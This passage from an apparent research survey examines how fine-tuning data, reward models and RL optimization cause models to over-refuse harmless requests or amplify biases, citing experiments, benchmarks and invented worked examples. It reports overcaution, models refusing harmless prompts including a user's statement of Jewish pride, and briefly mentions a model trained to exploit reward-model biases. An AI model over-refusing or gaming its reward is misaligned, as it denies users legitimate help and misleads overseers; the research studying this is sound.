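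Refusals can also spread across topics. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, such as requests for targeted propaganda. In the most extreme version, refusals of these requests rose from 9% to 85%. On XSTest, a benchmark of alarming but harmless prompts on many topics, they rose from 2% to 74%. In log-odds, that is a change of 4.0 on the intended target and 4.9 on prompts that the model should have answered. (The 2% represents only 5 of 250 prompts, so the second figure is imprecise.)

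They reduced the problem by adding pairs of closely related harmful and harmless prompts to the training data. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. With the model trained without the pairs as the baseline, the directional score is (.288 − .042) / 2 = .123. This would count as bias amplification under the metric because refusal now depends more strongly on harmfulness, although that is what the developers wanted.

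The wording of the example refusals also affects how often a model over-refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated refusals into a stock sentence ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of the danger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the safety responses. The model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on the stock sentence followed by the explanation, 71% when trained on the explanation alone, and 80% when the explanation named the specific danger. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6% on both test sets. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock sentence leads models to associate refusal with superficial cues.

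If such examples already make the base policy over-refuse, reinforcement learning starts from a higher over-refusal rate. Comparing only the data with the finished policy would then wrongly attribute that earlier increase to reinforcement learning.

### Optimizing against a known reward

Experiments that count refusals after optimization against a known reward are harder to find. The most informative is the work by Mu and colleagues, who repaired their human safety data after the failed first run and then compared three rewards. The first came from a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. The second came from one trained on the same judgments plus the human safety data. The third was the helpfulness reward plus a score based on written rules:

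total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

Each φᵢ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement is true, such as "the response refuses" or "the response judges the user", or a combination of such estimates. The researchers fitted the weights wᵢ so that responses would rank in the order the written policy required, with any refusal of a harmless request at the bottom. Team members then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

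| Reward used in PPO | Harmless requests refused | Responses without unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 15.3% | 100% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 3.0% | 97.3% |

Relative to the first policy, the log-odds of refusing a harmless request were 2.2 higher with the human safety data and 0.5 higher with the rules. These differences do not quite measure amplification, because each safety arm also had its own fine-tuning examples, so the three policies started from different points. In a further run on a smaller model, Mu and colleagues applied the rules during PPO but left the safety examples out of fine-tuning. That model over-refused more than one trained with both, so at least in this case the fine-tuning examples reduced over-refusal.

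The same experiments show how errors in a reward can turn into refusals. When a smaller language model checked the rules, over-refusals became more common. The smallest of the four checkers judged 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest 94%. Mu and colleagues think the reward mostly encouraged refusing when the checker was weak. Increasing the share of harmful prompts during PPO made the policy safer but also more likely to over-refuse.

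A newer experiment shows how a reward for one kind of prompt can change responses to another. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. The aim was to make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On harmful prompts, the reward was

harmfulness of the reasoning (up to 0.3) + safety of the answer

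and on harmless prompts it was a helpfulness score, averaged from a general reward model and a language-model judge. The harmless prompts were there partly to stop the policy from learning to refuse everything, since a refusal is always a safe answer.

When the whole response received the sum of the two rewards, harmful reasoning kept increasing on harmful prompts. It also appeared on harmless prompts, where nothing rewarded it, and the answers there became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately prevented this. Kim and Kumar report that the resulting model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size. They tracked helpfulness, not refusals, in the summed-reward version, so that result shows that a reward's effects can spread to other prompts, but not that the summed reward caused over-refusal.

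The evidence that fine-tuning data cause over-refusal is stronger than the evidence that optimization magnifies it. The PPO results show that the reward matters, but a clean test would start several runs from the same policy, vary only the reward between them, and count refusals of plain, alarming and harmful prompts before and after optimization.

### Counting refusals

The simplest refusal detector searches for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", as Xue and colleagues did. It catches stock refusals but misses polite evasions. It would also miss most refusals by a model trained only on explanations, so Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge. They counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as refusals. The judge agreed well with human ratings (a kappa of .81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

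Language-model judges seem more reliable at classifying refusals than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and had two judges from different developers classify every response. The over-refusal rates measured by the two judges correlated at .990 across models and benchmarks, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only .356, mainly because the judges treated answers with disclaimers or partial help differently.

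XSTest and OR-Bench are the standard benchmarks for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless handwritten prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful counterparts. OR-Bench is much larger and consists mainly of machine-generated prompts that look harmful but are not. The table shows over-refusal rates from Al Hasan and Biswas for some of the models, with recalculated values in the last column.

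| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest, as published | XSTest, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9% | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 16.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The recalculation is needed because the published XSTest rates correspond to whole numbers of refusals out of 450, the number of harmless and harmful prompts together, but the margins of error fit a sample of 250, the number of harmless prompts. If the refusals of harmless prompts were divided by 450 instead of 250, the true rates are 1.8 times as high as the published ones. This would also explain why the paper describes several models as refusing much more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, although few of the published rates show that difference.

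Models rank differently for over-refusal on OR-Bench and XSTest, whichever set of figures is used. Airavata, an Indian model, had by far the highest rate in the audit on OR-Bench but one of the lower rates on XSTest. A change measured on only one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to over-refusal on other harmless prompts.

Policies can wrongly refuse real users' requests even more often than test prompts. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, the policy trained with human safety data refused 4.5% of 198 XSTest prompts. It refused 15.3% of a larger set that combined those prompts with real requests that a moderation filter had flagged but people had judged harmless. If the two figures are comparable, it refused roughly 40% of the added requests.

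XSTest is also a weak measure of progress because developers now train on it. Lu and colleagues used its 250 harmless prompts in the first stage of their method and also list XSTest among their evaluation benchmarks. A low refusal rate after such training may show only that the model has learned these prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas audited only non-proprietary models from 2025 or earlier, so their rates don't describe the leading models of late 2026. Their comparison of over-refusal with harmful compliance will probably stay relevant longer. The two had almost no correlation across the 21 models (−.03). Airavata refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 12% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

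In another case from the audit, the prompt feature is a social group, as in the original fairness research. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% overall, but 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people and 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B also refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Because the audit tested only finished models, these differences could come from any stage of training. Running the same prompts through each model's base policy would show whether optimization widened them.

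## Separating the contributions of data, reward model and optimization

Comparing a finished model with an earlier version shows that a behaviour changed, but not why. Suppose a pretrained model uses bulleted lists in 5% of its answers and the finished chatbot uses them in 60%. Supervised fine-tuning, the preference comparisons, the reward model or the optimization could each account for most of the rise. The two measurements may also differ for reasons unrelated to training, such as the choice of prompts.

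### Fine-tuning on examples

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small language models before alignment training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after PPO or DPO. They used about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with the winning responses serving as the data for supervised fine-tuning. In one test, they asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about social groups. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. Most of this rise came from supervised fine-tuning, before the training used any rewards or comparisons.

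Other behaviours changed at other steps. The models' tendency to reveal information they had been told to keep private grew mainly during PPO or DPO. Toxicity rose slightly during fine-tuning and fell again afterwards, though these changes were small enough to be noise. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to imitate winning responses that were sometimes toxic, while PPO and DPO taught them that losing responses were usually worse. If so, a behaviour can show no net change because two steps shifted it in opposite directions.

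The increase in agreement may have little to do with stereotypes. In a separate test, the models answered whether each of 983 actions was morally wrong, and the correct answer was always "yes". The average error rate fell from 57% to about 40%, which the paper reports as an improvement in ethics. A model that had only become more likely to answer "yes" would show both changes. Including some innocent actions would have distinguished better moral judgment from this tendency.

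### Biases present from the start

The base policy may already have the bias. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave models openings to continue, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and used a classifier to find continuations that portrayed the person negatively. For one model, Pythia 2.8B, such continuations were 14.7 percentage points more common for transgender and nonbinary identities than for binary ones. This gap was the same in the pretrained model as after fine-tuning and DPO. Someone who audited only the finished model could easily have attributed the gap to alignment training.

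Reward models can inherit biases too, because developers usually build them from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, but started some from Llama and others from Gemma. They then used each model to score single-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

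With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, which still did not close the gap between reward models based on Qwen and the others. A reward can therefore contain a preference that inspecting the comparisons would not reveal.

### Test prompts that differ from the training prompts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much a mismatch in prompts can matter. They compared pictures of people in 62 occupations generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. On average, the gender imbalance was 12.57 percentage points larger in the generated pictures.

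However, captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is unusual for the job. Among training pictures of mechanics, captions stated the gender in 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men. The test prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic", never mentioned gender, so the researchers repeated the comparison with better-matched texts.

| Texts compared | Amplification (points) |
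|---|---|
| Test prompts and all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Test prompts and captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 |
| Test prompts and the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Test prompts and similar captions that do not state a gender | 4.35 |
| Captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The last row overstates how faithful the model is, because many captions specify which gender to draw. For captions that don't, the amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain all of the remaining amplification.

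Language models raise the same problem. In their survey experiment, Liu and colleagues found amplification on questions covered in training. On other questions, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less, and the shift levelled off as the data became more lopsided. Measurements of amplification should therefore include both held-out prompts from the comparison dataset and prompts from the intended use, with separate results for each.

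### Data written by earlier models

The contributions of data and optimization are harder to separate when an earlier version of the policy generated the data. This is common because annotators usually compare responses sampled from the fine-tuned policy. Developers may also reuse a trained model's outputs as examples, as OpenAI did with responses that mentioned goblins.

Suppose a base policy uses lists in 20% of its responses, and optimization at η = 1, with a reward gap of 0.5, raises this to 29%. The developers fine-tune their next model on the optimized policy's responses, so its base policy also uses lists 29% of the time. The same optimization now raises the rate to 40%. If the developers compare the second model only with its training data, they will attribute 11 percentage points to optimization and the other 29 to the data. But 9 of those 29 points came from the first round of optimization.

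Filtering out visible examples of the behaviour may not stop a model from learning it. Liu and colleagues trained models to favour one group's opinions, then used them to write answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions. Student models trained on these answers still acquired the preferences.

A model can also learn about reward-model biases from documents that describe them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on documents describing 52 such biases, then used DPO to make it exploit most of them. After DPO, the model also showed increased exploitation of five biases that the researchers had filtered out of the DPO data.

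### Measuring after every stage

The first step in separating the causes is to save a checkpoint after each training stage and test every checkpoint on the same prompts. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, did this with the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They used 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and repeated each one 30 times. A request counted as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8% for the pretrained model to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

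They also embedded each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The share of requests with a bias that survived this rewording rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% over training. Most of the biased requests in the finished model had therefore become biased after pretraining, but most of the biases that survived rewording may well date from pretraining. Part of the first increase may also come from the prompt format, because the pretrained model received a plain question-and-answer template.

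Ratios between checkpoints can exaggerate the effect of a later training stage. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much less often models summarize a document faithfully when its main claim contradicts what they have learned. For Tulu 3 8B, this gap was 6.3 points after supervised fine-tuning and 26.1 points after DPO, which is 4.1 times as large. But DPO inherited the fine-tuned model's gap, so it added only 19.8 points. In the paper's own training run, fine-tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1, so the gap more than doubled even though the two stages contributed similar amounts.

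A clear jump at one stage doesn't mean that the training method caused it. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless and a harmful request. The message stopped before the result, and Nguyen measured which result the model predicted. In the Instruct version of OLMo, a bias towards the harmless request appeared at the DPO stage. The Think version went through the same sequence of stages but never developed the bias. The DPO data for the Instruct version compared chat responses, while the data for the Think version compared the outputs of a strong and a weak reasoning model.

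Some biases barely change after fine-tuning. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that a stereotype score for OLMo 2 1B was .591 after supervised fine-tuning, .599 after DPO and .594 after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the large rise that Li and colleagues found, which came mostly during fine-tuning.

Finding no change in a bias after a training stage is informative only if the stage changed the model noticeably. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested how easily cues in a prompt sway a model's answer, and found that this susceptibility rose during the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 tests. It treats a null result for a 70-billion-parameter model as weak evidence, because reinforcement learning had changed that model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. Reporting the KL divergence for each stage would help readers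 judge such cases.

### Changing one stage at a time

Checkpoints show when a behaviour changed. To find out why, one has to repeat the training with one stage changed and the others held fixed. A thorough version would include these steps:

1. Fit reward models to the original comparisons and to a version balanced for the behaviour, then optimize the same base policy against each.
2. Fit further reward models to the same comparisons, but start from a different language model.
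3. Optimize against the original reward, against the reward with the feature removed, and against a reward for the feature alone.
4. Repeat these runs at several values of η, or of N in best-of-N sampling.
5. Repeat the most important runs with a second base policy and several random seeds.

**Changing the data.** Zahraei and colleagues reran only the DPO stage after rebuilding the comparisons so that faithful summaries won where they had previously lost. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7, which they describe as halving it. But if both runs started from the fine-tuned model, which had a gap of 9.7, the part added by DPO fell from about 12 points to 1, and nearly all of it would depend on the comparisons. Because the new comparisons actively rewarded faithfulness, leaving out the old ones without replacing them would better test how much they had contributed.

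The same experiment can't show whether another algorithm would have learned the same thing from the original comparisons. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence of the algorithm's effect, because they used balanced data in every stage except the last, so the last stage started from a nearly neutral model. They found weaker amplification when that stage used GRPO.

**Changing the reward.** Rewarding one feature alone, as Singhal and colleagues did with length, shows what effect that reward can have by itself. Removing the feature from the reward shows how much of the change remains because good answers in the base policy already tend to have it. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones contain lists, but adds a bonus of 0.5 for a list to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The optimization strength η is 1.

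| Reward | Rate of lists | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 20.0% | – |
| Correctness only | 24.6% | 0.27 |
| Lists only | 29.2% | 0.50 |
| Both | 35.0% | 0.77 |

The separate effects are 4.6 and 9.2 percentage points, which add up to less than the combined 15.0. In log-odds, they add up exactly, because a fixed bonus for lists multiplies the odds of a list by the same factor whatever else the reward contains. With a real reward model, a sum far below the combined effect would suggest that the reward for a list depends on the rest of the answer, or that the attempt to remove the feature also removed something else.

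A curve of the behaviour against optimization strength starts at η = 0 or N = 1, where the policy is still the base policy. This starting point shows how much of the behaviour came from earlier stages. Best-of-N sampling takes the least compute to begin with, since each new reward model can rescore the same responses. If PPO changes the behaviour much more than best-of-N does with the same reward model and a similar KL divergence, the training algorithm may be responsible.

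**Changing the base policy.** In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B, each on its own dataset and, separately, on the other's. They used three random seeds per combination, which produced 12 models. They measured 32 cognitive biases in each, such as the framing effect, in which a "90% survival rate" sounds better than a "10% mortality rate".

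Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. On a scale where 0 means that groups overlap and 1 that they are completely separate, grouping by pretrained model scored .104 and grouping by dataset .028. Both scores are low, and much of the variation followed neither grouping. The two pretrained models also have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of the pretraining text.

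Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, so a single run per combination could have been misleading about them. Averaging over the three seeds brought the models' biases closer to those of the original fine-tuned versions.

### Shares that depend on the order of subtraction

An increase measured in such experiments can be divided into shares, for instance 60% from the data and 40% from optimization, only if the effects are additive, and in policy optimization they usually aren't.

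In the following invented example, the base policy uses lists in 20% of its responses. Reward models fitted to the biased data have a reward gap of 0.5, and those fitted to the balanced data still have a gap of 0.1. η is 1 for weak optimization and 4 for strong optimization.

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 22% | 27% |
| Biased data | 29% | 65% |

Going from balanced data and weak optimization to biased data and strong optimization raises the rate by 43 points. There are two ways to divide this increase:

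| | Due to the data | Due to optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data first | 29 − 22 = 7 | 65 − 29 = 36 |
| Change the optimization first | 65 − 27 = 38 | 27 − 22 = 5 |

Biased data alone adds 7 points and strong optimization alone adds 5, while the other 31 points of the increase appear only when the two occur together. The data accounts for about a sixth of the increase if biased data is introduced first, and almost nine tenths if strong optimization is. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in whether they attribute the 31 points to the data.

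Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 points for the data and 20.5 for optimization, which are their Shapley values. The average splits the interaction between them by convention, and it hides the fact that neither change has much effect alone.

Switching to log-odds doesn't solve the problem here. When every list earns the same bonus, the change in log-odds is η times the reward gap, and there is no natural way to divide a product between its factors, just as one can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. One can still say that the biased data made the reward gap five times as large and strong optimization made η four times as large, so together they made the change in log-odds 20 times as large, from 0.1 to 2.0. These multiples are the same whichever change is made first.

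For developers who want to fix a model, a more practical question is how much the behaviour would fall if they changed one stage of their existing pipeline. Balancing the data would lower the rate from 65% to 27%, and weakening the optimization would lower it to 29%. These reductions add up to more than the whole increase, so they are not shares of it. But they show that either change would be enough on its own, so developers can choose between them based on their other effects.

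The models that Ovalle and colleagues tested form a two-by-two design, because some went through supervised fine-tuning before DPO and others did not. The table gives the percentage-point gap in negative portrayals and the effect of DPO in each case.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | DPO only | Both | Effect of DPO without fine-tuning | Effect of DPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
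| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 | −3.83 | +0.15 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 | −3.36 | +2.98 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 | −0.18 | +3.43 |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 | +5.62 | +0.78 |

For Pythia 6.9B, DPO reduced the gap when it started from the pretrained model and increased it when it started from the fine-tuned one, so even the sign of its contribution depends on the order of subtraction. For Llama 13B, DPO increased the gap in both cases, but much more without fine-tuning, so the interaction between DPO and fine-tuning differs between base policies. Each gap has a margin of error of about one point, which accounts only for the sampling of texts. With one training run per cell, some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

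Ovalle and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on winning responses teaches models to reproduce the harmful content in some of those responses, and that DPO then reinforces it, but they did not test this. Liu and colleagues found that when a model already favoured one group before DPO, DPO on balanced data left most of that preference in place, while a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed it.

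### When only the finished model is available

Outsiders often can't rerun any stage of training. If both the base policy π₀ and the trained policy π are public, they can still compare the probabilities the two models give the same response. The ratio π/π₀ shows which responses training favoured. It doesn't show whether the reward for them was large or the optimization was strong, because the optimal policy depends only on the product of the reward and the optimization strength η.

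Christian and colleagues point out that this ratio can be computed for any two models, as if one had been trained from the other. The raw ratio can be extreme for words that neither model would use, so they weight its logarithm by the average of the two models' probabilities. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model was "Freedom". At the opposite end of the scale were "Love" and, even further out, a marker for bold text. Since neither model was trained from the other, the scores describe how the models differ but can't be traced to a stage of training.

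If only the finished model is available, rewording the prompts gives weak evidence of whether a bias predates fine-tuning. Vo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned and pretrained OLMo models had the same top answer 62% of the time for the biases most robust to rewording, and 21% of the time for the least robust. This result comes from one model and one kind of question, so it may not hold for behaviours such as flattery or refusals.

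Researchers can also apply best-of-N sampling to the finished model with a public reward model. This shows whether further optimization against that reward would strengthen the behaviour, but the developers may have used a different reward. They can still compare how often the finished model shows the behaviour with what people want, and the result may be reason enough to change the model. To call the behaviour amplified, researchers need an earlier checkpoint or the training data.

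Ovalle and colleagues call for open access to the initial reference model, the preference data, the reward model and the fine-tuning procedure to make such investigations possible. With access to all four, outside researchers could run the swaps themselves.
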